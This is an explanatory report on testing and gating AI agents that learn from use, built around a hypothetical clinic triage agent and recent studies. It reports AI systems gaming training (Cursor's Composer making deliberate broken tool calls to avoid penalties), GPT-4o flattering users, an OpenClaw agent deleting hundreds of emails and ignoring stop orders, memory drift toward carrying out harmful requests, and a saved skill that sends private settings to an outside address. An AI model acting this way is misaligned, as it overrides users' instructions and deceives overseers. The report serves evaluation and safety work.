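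The clinic should therefore treat the agent's stated reason as a hypothesis to test. To check whether the phone call mattered for the woman with the reading of 86, it can run her case 30 times with the call in her record and 30 times without it. If the agent marks her urgent in all 30 runs with the call and in only 4 without it, the call made the difference. Repetition is essential because both answers and explanations vary between runs, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of explanations have to allow for this variation.

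### Principles or remembered cases

Testers can check vendors' claim that agents reason from principles in a similar way, by varying how a case looks separately from its relevant facts. An agent that reasons from the aims of the work and the relevant facts should decide according to those facts, however the case looks, whereas the decisions of an agent that recalls similar cases should follow appearance.

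| Change to the case | Prediction if it reasons from principles | Prediction if it recalls similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| New appearance, same deciding fact | Same decision | Decision may change |
| Same appearance, different deciding fact | Decision changes | Same decision |

For the second row, the clinic might edit the nurse's note to say that the woman phoned because her husband had nearly fainted. The record would still contain a low reading, two heart drugs and a near-faint, so it would look like the original. But the reason to override her cardiologist's advice would no longer apply, and an agent that follows the facts should now file the reading. For the first row, the clinic could describe the woman's own near-faint in unusual words, or place it in a long note about something else.

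Karvonen and colleagues found a clear case of a model going by appearance when they asked Gemma 3, another Google model, about a short piece of code that produced random numbers from 2 to 11. The code called its two inputs "max" and "min", and the model wrongly gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", which doesn't change how the code works, the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30. It could evidently work out the answer, but the familiar names led it to follow a familiar pattern instead. An agent may therefore reason from principles in one case and go by resemblance in the next.

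General tests of reasoning are less informative than they used to be. SimpleBench has more than 200 trick questions, designed so that models can't rely on memorised patterns. Nine people averaged 83.7%, and for a long time no model matched them, but the benchmark's site has now crossed out its statement that people outperform every tested model. This weakens the argument that language models can only repeat what they have seen, but it doesn't show that an agent will apply the right principle to a patient with an unusual combination of illnesses.

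Testing an agent on varied examples of the organisation's own work can help show whether it decides like cases alike. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) gave agents ten versions of each type of office task, with different records and values but the same operation. The best agent completed 78.7% of the tasks, but completed all ten versions for only 40.6% of the task types. An agent that fully understood an operation should complete all ten, although some of the failures were probably random.

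No single result would prove the claim. The best evidence would be decisions that change with the relevant facts, stay the same when other facts change, and remain accurate as cases become less like anything in the agent's training text. This matters to an organisation because an agent that recalls similar cases is likely to do worst on unfamiliar patients, who are also the hardest to test for.

### Human experts are inconsistent too

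Defenders of AI agents reply that people are no better, and on consistency they have a good case. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reviews a century of research on examiners. In one British medical examination, differences in strictness between examiners changed about one in 25 pass or fail results. In another study, 28 people marking programming work with the same marking guide barely agreed with one another or with their own earlier marks. The clinicians in Kim and colleagues' remote-monitoring study were also less consistent with themselves than the agent was. People also rationalise, giving sincere explanations that leave out what influenced them.

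This is a good reason not to demand perfect consistency from an agent that takes over a judgement people make now. It is a much weaker reason when the agent replaces a rulebook. The rulebook was already consistent, and organisations often write rules because their experts disagree. If the clinic gives up that consistency, it should get something in return, such as fewer missed cases.

The comparison also leaves out scale. If 50 loan officers each have their own prejudices, an applicant refused by one may be accepted by another, and some prejudices cancel out. When one agent decides every application, its preference for certain applicants affects every decision. Priest cites the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who argue that arbitrary decisions are morally more serious when a single system makes them on a large scale.

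Human inconsistency does not excuse an organisation from testing its agent. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* compares AI examiners with human ones and concludes that "any examiner, human or AI, must be validated". An agent is also far easier to test than a person. A doctor cannot judge the same patient 30 times with one fact removed and no memory of the earlier attempts. Karvonen and colleagues' automated system ran 5 to 15 such experiments on a single puzzling behaviour for about one or two dollars. A clinic could run similar experiments on a decision that a patient disputes, provided it has kept a copy of the agent that made the decision.

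## How agents change in use, and what has gone wrong

The clinic can rerun an old decision from a saved copy of the agent only if the copy includes everything that shaped the decision. Saving the written instructions isn't enough if the agent also drew on thousands of stored memories, or if the company hosting the language model has since altered it. An adaptive agent can change in several places, some far easier to inspect than others.

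### Where changes happen

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) names four parts of an agent that can change: its memory, tools, workflow and language model. Memory holds records of earlier cases and lessons drawn from them, such as a note that one patient's pressure is usually in the high eighties. Many agents also save skills, which are written procedures that the agent loads when they seem relevant to a task. Some write their own tools. The workflow sets the order of the steps and how the agent combines several attempts into one answer.

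The model changes only if someone trains it further, but this can happen often. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor retrains its coding model on users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. At that pace, each version of the clinic's agent would handle only about 150 readings, too few to estimate its failure rate well.

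A supplier can also change a hosted model without anyone at the clinic doing anything. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT during the model's first year. The model kept the same name throughout.

| Where the change is | Can people read it? | Can they compare versions? | Can they undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Yes, but there may be thousands of entries | Yes, entry by entry | They can delete an entry, but lessons drawn from it may remain |
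| Instructions and skills | Yes | Yes, line by line | They can restore the old file, but lessons learned while the new one was in use may remain |
| Tools and workflow | Yes, if they can read code | Yes, line by line | They can restore the old code |
| Model weights (parameters) | No | Only by testing both versions | Yes, if someone kept the old weights |
| Supplier's hosted model | No | Only by testing, while the old version is available | Only if the supplier still offers the old version |

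### How one case becomes a lasting change

Chen and colleagues divide adaptation into five steps: the agent acts, receives feedback, proposes possible changes, selects one (or none) and stores it.

Suppose the clinic's agent marks a man with a reading of 88 as urgent. A nurse phones him, learns that he is well and that his cardiologist expects low readings, and marks the alert as unnecessary. The agent proposes two possible lessons. One is that this man's cardiologist accepts pressures in the high eighties, and the other is that such pressures are fine for patients on two heart drugs. Either would have given the right answer for this man. If the agent selects whichever lesson would have prevented the most past false alarms, it will probably choose the broader one. The next day it applies that lesson to the woman who nearly fainted getting out of bed, and files her reading of 86.

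Selection therefore needs a check more than any other step. Chen and colleagues point out that success on one case is evidence that a lesson is useful but doesn't justify applying it more widely. They also recommend separate permissions for storing information and for acting on it. The clinic could let the agent keep the nurse's comment in the man's record but not use it in decisions about anyone else.

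### Meta's compliance agent

The compliance agent that Meta described in September 2026 has checks at most of these steps. It helps experts with assessments that used to take days of research.

More than 200 text files, called knowledge files, hold the company's positions and definitions, along with tests of whether a question belongs to this area. All procedures, such as what to examine first and which knowledge files to load, are in separate files called recipes, which contain no facts about the subject. Each knowledge file lists the files it depends on and the files that use it, so an editor can trace what a change might affect.

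When an expert corrects the agent, software checks whether the agent could have reached the right answer from its material. If so, a recipe is at fault; otherwise, some knowledge is missing. If the experts disagree among themselves, the software leaves the question for them to discuss. An earlier version inferred the cause from the form of the correction, which often led to the wrong diagnosis. For instance, if an expert supplied a fact, it attributed the error to a gap in the knowledge files.

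AI agents then draft the smallest edit that should fix the problem, and the edit goes through several checks.

1. Another agent, which sees the edit but not the reasons for it, looks for contradictions and for cases the edit might break.
2. An ordinary program looks for structural faults, such as references to missing files.
3. The agent handles the original case again, and a judge model that doesn't know what changed compares the new answer with the expert's correction.
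4. The agent answers a set of regression questions. If it does worse than before, the software drafts a new edit.
5. A human expert reviews the edit. Once it is approved, the corrected case joins the regression tests.

After six weeks of development, experts rated the agent's output useful "almost all the time", and assessments took minutes instead of days. Meta reports no regressions across its rounds of improvement.

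These results are encouraging but hard to assess, because Meta doesn't give the size of the test set, an error rate or a comparison with a rulebook. "No regressions" means the agent did no worse on the tests it was given. By the 3/*n* rule, 60 clean tests would still allow a failure rate of up to 5%, and 3,000 would allow up to 0.1%. Repeated attempts weaken the evidence further, because the software shows the drafting agents where the last edit failed, and they may eventually produce an edit that passes the tests but is wrong for other cases.

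An expert can also find a draft "useful" and still have to correct mistakes in it. The agent pauses for experts to check its reasoning and refers ambiguous questions to them, so the results reflect the agent and the experts working together.

*Agent Gym*, by Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google Cloud (2026), describes a different design that leaves the agent unchanged and corrects its output afterwards. Experts approve each correction rule, and exact conditions determine when it applies. The system keeps both the original and corrected answers, so people can remove a bad rule without altering the agent. Engineers can also build frequent corrections into the agent itself, but they would then have to test it again.

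### Laboratory tests: harmless work can make an agent less cautious

Shao and colleagues use the word "misevolution" for adaptation that leads to unintended results. In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large Chinese model, worked through three rounds of ordinary software repairs and saved strategies from them, with no change to the model's weights. Before the repairs, the agent refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code and carried out 0.6%. With its saved strategies, it refused 54.4% and carried out 20.6%. It neither refused nor completed the rest.

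In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the longer prompt might have caused this, regardless of what the strategies said. They gave seven models memories from harmless web and household tasks, and every model then carried out more harmful requests on all three safety tests. On one test of web browsing, the share of harmful requests carried out rose from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o. When the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, the figures were 17% and 38%, so the content of the memories caused most of the change.

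Zhao and colleagues think this happens because memories of completed tasks describe how to finish a job but rarely when to stop. A routine for lighting a flame is harmless in one household task and dangerous in another. Retrieving more memories at a time made the agents less safe, even though each memory was harmless. Memories of refusing harmful requests helped, but also made the agents refuse harmless requests.

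A clinic's agent will receive few malicious requests, but it could drift in a similar way. Most readings need no action, so its memory would fill with examples of filing them. If an agent's memories make it favour whatever it has done most often, it might begin to file readings that need a call. Neither study tested this.

Agents can also reuse tools for work the tools don't suit. Shao and colleagues had eight models build a tool for a harmless task and then gave them a similar task with a security risk. On average, 65.5% of the 25 cases ended unsafely. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool to remove names, phone numbers and similar details from customer data, then used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

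Changes to an agent's workflow can be hard to judge even when people can read them. In another of Shao and colleagues' experiments, software spent 20 rounds improving an agent's workflow for programming tasks. The winning version made three attempts at each task and combined them into one answer. The share of harmful requests the agent carried out rose from 54.4% to 83.1%, even though the change looks harmless. The combining step tended to favor the most detailed attempt, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous one.

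### Laboratory tests: shortcuts that earned good ratings

Shao and colleagues also tested whether agents learn bad habits from high ratings. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent a history of past actions and their ratings, then a new request. After a history in which refunds earned high ratings, a service agent might offer a refund that the customer hadn't asked for. In one medical case, an agent reassured a person who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Leading models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose an unsafe action in more than 60% of cases with the histories and in none without them.

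Newer models have replaced all of these, but the problem remains. In February 2026 the same Shanghai laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which repeats the test on 11 more recent models. The table shows how often three of them gave unsafe answers, first without the histories and then with them.

| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
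| GPT-5.2 | 40% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% → 90% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Ten of the 11 models became less safe. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the failure isn't inevitable. But memories of harmless tasks made that model less safe in Zhao and colleagues' test, so an agent can resist one kind of misleading memory and not another.

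The test has only 40 cases across four areas, so one case changes an area's figure by 10 points. Ten of the models also gave unsafe sales answers without any history, which none had done in 2025, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. The researchers wrote the histories themselves, so the results show how agents respond to a skewed record, but not how often a record becomes skewed in normal use.

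Shao and colleagues came closer to normal use by simulating 100 rounds of customer service with an older model and testing the agent after every ten. The agent remained safe until round 60, when it abruptly became unsafe. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds lead to good ratings. This was one simulation with only ten test requests each time, but it suggests that a clinic can't rely on noticing a gradual decline, because a single badly rated or overpraised case might be enough to make an agent unsafe.

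Adding a warning to the prompt helps only somewhat. When Shao and colleagues told agents to treat memories as references, not rules, the average share of unsafe answers fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. In the 2026 test, a safety warning reduced GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe answers from 100% to zero in sales but left it at 100% in service.

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave agents memories that mixed correct and misleading information, then added simulated users who praised risky shortcuts and criticised careful answers. On tasks that involved tools, the model DeepSeek-V3.2 gave unsafe responses in 73.5% of cases in the first round and 94.0% in the third. Without the users' feedback, the rate rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Most of the unsafe responses therefore came from the misleading initial memories, and feedback had increased the rate further by the third round.

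A tool for correcting memories, combined with a safety prompt, reduced one model's rate of unsafe answers in the third round from 76.9% to 16.7% on written questions. On tasks that involved tools, the rate fell only from 83.1% to 70.0%.

### Laboratory tests: mistakes copied from one memory to the next

Deleting a wrong lesson doesn't always remove its effects. Suppose the clinic's agent uses its overbroad lesson about heart drugs to file 20 readings. Nobody phones those patients, so nobody complains, and the agent's records show 20 apparently successful decisions. The agent then draws a second lesson from those records, that filing such readings causes no trouble. If an engineer finds and deletes the first lesson, the second remains.

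In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction. They ran agents through ten rounds of simulated household, shopping and science tasks, then tested them on tasks the agents hadn't learned from. The average success rate across three models differed among the four kinds of memory.

| What the agent keeps | Average success |
|---|---|
| Records of past tasks | 53.5% |
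| Lessons drawn from the records | 49.0% |
| Both | 49.3% |
| Records only, with temporary guidance drawn from them when needed | 59.9% |

The researchers also compared versions of the agent that differed only in whether they kept their guidance after each task. Discarding it raised the success rate in all four comparisons, from 26.7% to 54.7% in one and from 92.7% to 96.0% in another.

This is good evidence that stored lessons can do harm, but weaker evidence that copied mistakes cause the harm. The researchers found that flawed lessons tended to follow earlier flawed lessons, which is consistent with copying but doesn't prove it. Discarding lessons doesn't remove the risk, because an agent can draw the same wrong conclusion again from records of its own mistakes. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports that a simulated driving agent that immediately stored its own imperfect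 runs did worse than a version whose stored runs were correct.

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces how the skills an agent saves can cause harm later. In one example, a user asks a coding agent for a script that sends a project's private settings to an outside address, and tells the agent to save the script as the team's standard. Much later, someone asks for the team's standard scripts, and the agent includes that one. Without the saved skill, the later request is safe.

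One study tested 21 combinations of agent software and methods for creating skills. Each run alternated malicious tasks with harmless ones, then finished with three harmless tasks in a new session, where only the saved skills carried over. All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new session. Learning improved performance on harmless tasks in 15 combinations, but it increased harm on malicious tasks in 17. An organisation that measured only its agent's usefulness could miss these harms.

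An attacker wrote 9 of the 21 tasks in each run, far more than most organisations would expect. All the agents, including Claude Code and Codex, also ran on the same Chinese model, so the results don't show how they behave with the models Anthropic and OpenAI normally supply.

An agent that passes a test soon after a correction may still repeat the error later. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026), a study of chatbots with long-term memory, describes errors that fade and then return in later conversations.

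### Failures in real deployments

Public accounts of real failures are much rarer than laboratory results. Three accounts that identify a cause involve a chatbot, a coding assistant and an email agent. None of the three involves a hospital or bank.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, confirm their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

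The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update because the other results were good. It later described that decision as "the wrong call". The user trial was a poor check because it measured users' approval, which the model had been partly trained to win.

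OpenAI began restoring the previous version on April 28, which took about 24 hours. It hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. An organisation using ChatGPT for advice in the week of the update would have been using a different version on Friday than on Wednesday, and might have learned of the change only from the answers.

Cursor's coding assistant, Composer, learned to avoid penalties in two ways. Its training ignored any attempt in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to make a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. It also learned to ask the user questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the second habit by monitoring how often the model edited code, and changed the training to stop both.

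Jackson and colleagues argue that it is harder for an agent to fool real users than to game a simulated test, so each attempt soon reveals a fault that engineers can repair. Composer supports this view, but GPT-4o is a counterexample because many users liked what the model had learned.

The clinic could repeat the mistake made with Composer. If nurses can mark "urgent" and "emergency" alerts as unnecessary but never review readings rated "monitor", the agent may learn to rate every difficult case "monitor". False alarms would fall, which would look like an improvement, but patients who needed a call that day would wait up to two weeks.

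The third failure occurred in February 2026, when Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to delete and to wait for her approval. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that the agent deleted hundreds of emails and ignored her messages telling it to stop. Yue's explanation, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, was that the agent had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the software condensed the agent's working record and lost the instruction to wait. A test with little data could not have exposed this fault.

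None of the three cases shows an agent going wrong through months of accumulated memories, the main failure described in the laboratory studies. Companies trained the first two models, and the email agent lost its instruction during a single job. Chen and colleagues reviewed 683 papers on agents that change themselves. They use a real security breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face as a running example, but acknowledge that it is not direct evidence of this kind of failure.

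The shortage of reports doesn't show that such failures are rare. Few organisations have run adaptive agents for long, and those that have may not publish their mistakes. Some failures would also go unnoticed, as the missing thyroid alerts in Boston did for more than three years.

### Testing again after a repair

Most of the research that Chen and colleagues reviewed concerns what enters an agent's memory, when the agent uses it and how to block a harmful action. They found little evidence on whether a repair also removes the lessons an agent derived from a bad one, or on what happens once the agent starts learning again. This is partly because one successful attack is enough to prove that an agent has a weakness, but to show that a bad lesson is gone, testers have to check everywhere it might have spread.

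The clinic's simplest repair is to restore the copy of the agent it saved before the bad lesson appeared, much as OpenAI returned to the earlier GPT-4o. But this also discards every good correction made since then. To remove only the bad lesson and the lessons derived from it, the clinic needs a record, started before anything went wrong, of which memories the agent used in each case and which cases led to each new lesson.

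Either way, the clinic should rerun the cases that exposed the fault, along with new cases of the same kind, since the agent may have memorised the old ones. It should then let a test copy of the agent learn from several weeks of ordinary readings and run both sets of cases again. If the agent passes the first time but fails the second, the clinic corrected the fault but not what caused the agent to learn it.

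## Testing each update before it is accepted

An organisation that lets an agent learn from use needs an update gate, a rule that decides whether a proposed change takes effect. The simplest gate tests each change on a set of test cases and keeps it if the score goes up. This works badly when the set is small and the same cases are reused for every change.

### Keeping whatever scores higher

Suppose the clinic tests each Sunday's update on the same 40 graded readings, and one update rewords a few memories without making any real difference. The agent's answers vary from run to run, so on 10 of the 40 readings only one of the two versions is right, and it is equally likely to be either. The new version then scores higher 38% of the time, so the clinic would accept about 19 out of 50 such updates as improvements. Even a harmful update, with only a 40% chance of being the right version on each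 of those 10 readings, would be accepted about one time in six.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares this to a researcher who tests many hypotheses on one dataset and keeps whatever looks significant. As the clinic chooses more changes for their effect on these 40 readings, the agent's score on them becomes a poorer guide to how it handles everyone else. Meta's compliance agent partly avoids this by adding each corrected case to its regression tests. A larger test set also helps, but halving the random error in the score takes four times as many readings.

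ZayxShawn tried the rule on three small Qwen models that answered school mathematics questions while another model proposed edits to their instructions. The models' answers varied at random, and no large improvement was available. The rule still accepted between 13 and 21 edits per run on average, because each had raised the score on 40 reused questions. On 120 fresh questions, 72% to 100% of the accepted edits did not help. The smallest model finished 4.9 percentage points less accurate than it started, while the largest lost no accuracy.

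### Small losses that add up

Small losses can add up if the gate tolerates them, even when every update is tested on a large, fresh test set. Suppose the clinic's agent starts with a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it catches 90% of the patients who need action, and a specificity of 80%, meaning that it correctly leaves alone 80% of the others. The gate compares each update with the previous version and accepts it if it improves one measure and worsens the other by no more than 5 points. If each update lowers sensitivity by 1 point and raises specificity by half a point, every update passes. After ten updates, sensitivity has fallen to 80%, a loss the clinic would have refused in a single update.

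Statisticians use the term bio-creep for the decline that can build up over a series of drug trials when each new drug can be accepted despite being slightly worse than the last. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, argue that the risk is greater for software because a maker can propose updates far more easily than a drug company can develop drugs.

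One remedy is to test every update against the original version. In the clinic's case, that would stop the decline by the sixth update, when the total loss passes 5 points. But this test doesn't protect later improvements. If the agent started at 80% sensitivity and has since improved to 90%, an update that lowers it to 77% can still pass because it is within 5 points of the original, even though it erases the entire gain.

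Feng and colleagues simulated both policies. In one simulation, each proposed update lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, with the losing measure alternating from one update to the next. Two updates in a row therefore left the software 1.25 points worse on both. In another, the proposals improved for 15 steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement.

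| Policy | Final sensitivity, declining updates | Final sensitivity, alternating updates |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Test against the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Test against the current version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Test against every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Specificity followed almost the same pattern. Testing against the current version did worst in the first simulation and best in the second, so a clinic that had seen only one simulation could easily have chosen the wrong policy.

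### Testing against every approved version

The policy in the last row of the table was close to the best in both simulations. It compares a proposed update with each approved version, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first comparison the update fails. Because it stops there, adding more comparisons doesn't raise the chance of a wrong approval.

The policy also limits errors across updates. Feng and colleagues set it to allow an average of at most 0.2 bad approvals in any window of 15 steps. The maker has an error budget, uses part of it on each new set of tests, and gets that part back when the tests drop out of the window. A second version of the policy also gives some budget back whenever an update proves to be a real improvement, so it allows more mistakes from a maker who is making progress.

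Strict testing delays good updates. In another simulation, the maker retrained a model on a growing set of patients, so most updates helped. All the policies that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of about 95%, but they reached it at different speeds. Average sensitivity over the whole run was 82.5% under the strict policy, 84.0% when updates were tested against the current version, 92.2% when every update was accepted, and 57.4% when the model was never updated. Strict testing is therefore useful mainly when some of the proposed updates are bad, which seems likely for an agent that draws its own lessons from nurses' comments.

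Feng and colleagues concede that no automatic policy they tried can limit errors forever without blocking many good updates. They suggest that experts review the whole system every couple of years and the policy handle the updates in between. The policy also needs newly graded cases, at least 200 per step in the simulations of declining and alternating updates, and the clinic would have to pay clinicians to grade them.

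### When the patients change

These guarantees assume the patients stay much the same. If they don't, an update can look good only because of when the clinic tested it. An agent that learned from January's readings may beat the old version in February, when many patients have flu, but do worse in July.

Feng and colleagues also simulated versions whose performance rose and fell out of step, so that a version that was worse on average was sometimes ahead. The strict policy ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for software that never changed. The gap was usually smaller than at the final step, but the policy still trailed by an average of 2.5 percentage points over the run. Feng and colleagues recommend checking that the ranking of versions is reasonably stable before relying on it.

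A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020), presents a method for learning which approval policy suits the circumstances. The software runs several policies side by side, ranging from accepting every update to making no predictions, and gives more weight to those that have recently done well. It can also abstain and pass a patient to a clinician, which counts as a fixed loss. This limits the average loss to roughly the loss from abstaining plus a margin, as long as the population changes by no more than a known amount from one step to the next.

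No fixed policy was best in all four simulated settings, but the learning method with 12 candidate policies matched or beat the best of them in each. Feng also used the records of over 40,000 intensive-care patients from 2009 to 2019 to predict deaths in hospital. A frozen model's average penalty for wrong predictions rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Over the whole period, the average was about 0.08 with the learning method and 0.075 with a policy that accepted every quarterly retraining, though nobody could have known in 2009 that accepting every retraining would do best. On restaurant and shop reviews, a frozen model's typical error in predicting star ratings rose from 0.85 to 1.15 stars over about ten years.

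So refusing all updates is also unsafe, as is never revising a rulebook. But Feng's method would be hard to apply to the clinic's agent. The method tracks only one measure of performance and needs the correct answer for every monitored case. It also averages the predictions of several versions, which makes sense for a risk score but not for a written decision about one patient.

### An acceptance test that can stop early

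ZayxShawn's PACE test deals with random variation in a single comparison. It runs the old and new versions on the same cases and keeps a running total of the evidence.

1. Start with evidence of 1.
2. Run both versions on the next case. If both are right or both are wrong, go to another case.
3. If only the new version is right, multiply the evidence by 1.5.
4. If only the old version is right, multiply the evidence by 0.5.
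5. If the evidence reaches 20, accept the change and stop. If the cases run out first, reject it.

Eight straight wins are enough, because 1.5<sup>8</sup> is 25.6, while seven give only 17.1. Each loss halves the evidence. With one loss, the new version needs ten wins (0.5 × 1.5<sup>10</sup> ≈ 28.8), because nine give 19.2, which is just short. With three losses, it needs 13 wins.

The threshold of 20 limits the risk of a wrong acceptance to 5%. If the new version is only as good as the old one, wins and losses are equally likely and the average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 1. The evidence then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with £1 can't have more than a one in 20 chance of ever reaching £20, because otherwise the game would pay out more than £1 on average. If the new version is worse, the chance of accepting it is lower still.

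This limit holds however often the clinic checks the evidence. With an ordinary significance test, checking after every case and stopping at the first good result raises the real error rate well above 5%.

ZayxShawn also planted a harmful instruction in the models' prompts, so that exactly one proposed edit, removing that instruction, would help a lot. In all five runs with each of two models, PACE accepted only that edit. The "higher score" rule accepted three or more edits per run on average, and 30% to 42% of them didn't help. PACE also needed about 18% fewer evaluations. But a conventional paired test with a fixed number of cases distinguished good edits from bad just as well. Most of the benefit therefore came from requiring strong evidence on matched cases, and stopping early mainly saved work.

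When no real gain was available, PACE accepted no more than one edit in three runs. These results are encouraging, but the setting was very simple. The models had at most 3 billion parameters, far fewer than those behind commercial agents, and ZayxShawn tested only edits to their instructions, not to stored memories, skills or tools.

The test can also miss real improvements. Removing a smaller planted problem was worth 18 points, of which PACE captured 14 on average. The multipliers cause part of this shortfall. A win adds less to the logarithm of the evidence than a loss takes away, so the evidence tends to grow only if the new version wins more than about 63% of the disagreements. An update that wins 60% would usually fail, however many readings the clinic had. With multipliers closer to 1, such as 1.2 and 0.8, it would eventually pass, but typically only after about 150 disagreements.

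### Limiting mistakes over a whole run

PACE's 5% limit applies to each decision, not to the whole run. If the clinic tests 50 useless updates in a year, it should expect up to 2.5 wrong acceptances, and the chance of at least one could be as high as 92%. The guarantee also doesn't cover cases where the software uses results on the same test set to decide which update to propose next.

The clinic could divide the 5% equally among the year's 50 updates. Each update would then need evidence of 1,000 instead of 20, which takes 18 straight wins instead of eight. An agent with no planned end date needs a scheme that gives each new test a smaller share of the total. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes such a scheme in an earlier system, the Statistical Gödel Machine, and builds on it in a design from JPMorgan.

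*Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also divides one error limit among all rounds of improvement. Round 2 gets a quarter of the first round's share, round 3 a ninth, and so on. If the clinic used these shares with PACE's multipliers, the update in week 50 would need 28 straight wins. Such a gate makes the agent very hard to change, even when the change would be good. At some point people would have to review the agent and set a new error limit.

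Wang and colleagues' gate compares a batch of proposed updates with the current version. A proposal must improve performance on the target tasks by a set amount without reducing performance on separate control tasks by more than a set amount. The gate processes the results in random order and stops once it has enough evidence to accept one proposal or reject them all.

The gate was tested on Qwen3.5-9B, a model that rewrote its own instructions. An edit was acceptable if it raised accuracy in mathematics by at least 2 points and lowered accuracy in general knowledge by no more than 2. Over 48 recorded rounds, the gate needed 19.4% of the results on average, and its verdict always matched the one from the full set. In 41 of the rounds, none of the eight proposed edits was acceptable.

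Wang and colleagues also tried a common shortcut, which accepts the first proposal that beats the current version on three target tasks without doing worse on a few control tasks. Over three runs, the shortcut accepted 22 changes, 18 of which didn't meet the requirements, and the model ended slightly worse at mathematics than it began. Their own gate accepted three changes, all of which met the requirements, and accuracy rose by 11 points. When they replayed the recorded rounds, the shortcut wrongly accepted a change in 58% of runs with three tasks and in 77% with 30. The rate was probably lower with three tasks because two versions often tie on so few, and the shortcut rejects ties.

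The error limit in this scheme covers only the fixed set of tasks, so an agent could still adapt to those tasks without improving on others. The researchers checked for this with 500 new mathematics questions. The final instructions scored an average of 4.9 points higher than the original ones, so at least some of the improvement carried over to new questions.

### A credit-screening simulation

All these tests depend on somebody knowing the right answer to each case. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) examines what happens when the organisation sees some kinds of error far more often than others, and when the right answers change.

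The simulated lender screens companies by their owners. The original rule flags a company if an owner's name matches certain lists or news reports and the owner holds at least 25% through the first company in the ownership chain. Partway through, the supervisor changes the interpretation by either raising the threshold, removing some kinds of match, or telling the lender to count the owner's effective stake along the whole chain. For example, if an owner with a matching name holds 40% of a firm that owns half the borrower, the effective stake is 20%, so the original rule flags the borrower but the effective-stake rule doesn't.

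After each change, the old screen flags too many companies. A program then proposes edits, such as a different threshold or a shorter list of matches. If small edits keep failing, it tries replacing the whole ownership check with another from a library. The gate accepts a proposal only if it meets two conditions on past cases:

- It reduces the kind of error that prompted it, and the whole 95% confidence interval for the reduction is above zero.
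- It gives a wrong answer on no more than 0.5% of the cases that the current version gets right.

Akhtyamov ran the simulation 90 times, with ten runs at each of three severities for each kind of change. The gate admitted 144 of 7,449 proposals, and none of those admitted increased errors on a separate half of the past cases. For comparison, Akhtyamov replaced the gate with a simpler check that admitted any proposal with fewer visible errors in recent cases. This version admitted 550 proposals, of which 309 were harmful. In 49 of the 90 runs, it ended up missing more than 10% of the companies it should have flagged.

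The table shows the average results at medium severity. The first figure in each cell is the share of acceptable companies that the screen wrongly flagged, and the second is the share of companies it should have flagged but missed.

| Change to the rule | No update | Simple check | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | 28.0% / 1.9% | 1.9% / 1.9% | 1.9% / 1.9% |
| Fewer kinds of match | 36.9% / 1.8% | 2.0% / 79.7% | 2.0% / 1.8% |
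| Effective ownership | 27.4% / 1.9% | 2.0% / 32.7% | 2.0% / 1.9% |

With fewer kinds of match, the simple check stopped flagging most of the companies that mattered. Judged only by false alarms, it would have seemed to work perfectly.

### Visible false alarms and hidden misses

The simple check failed because the lender's analysts review every flagged company but only 5% of the companies that the screen clears. They therefore see every false alarm, while 19 out of 20 missed cases stay hidden. A program designed to reduce visible errors can do well by flagging fewer companies.

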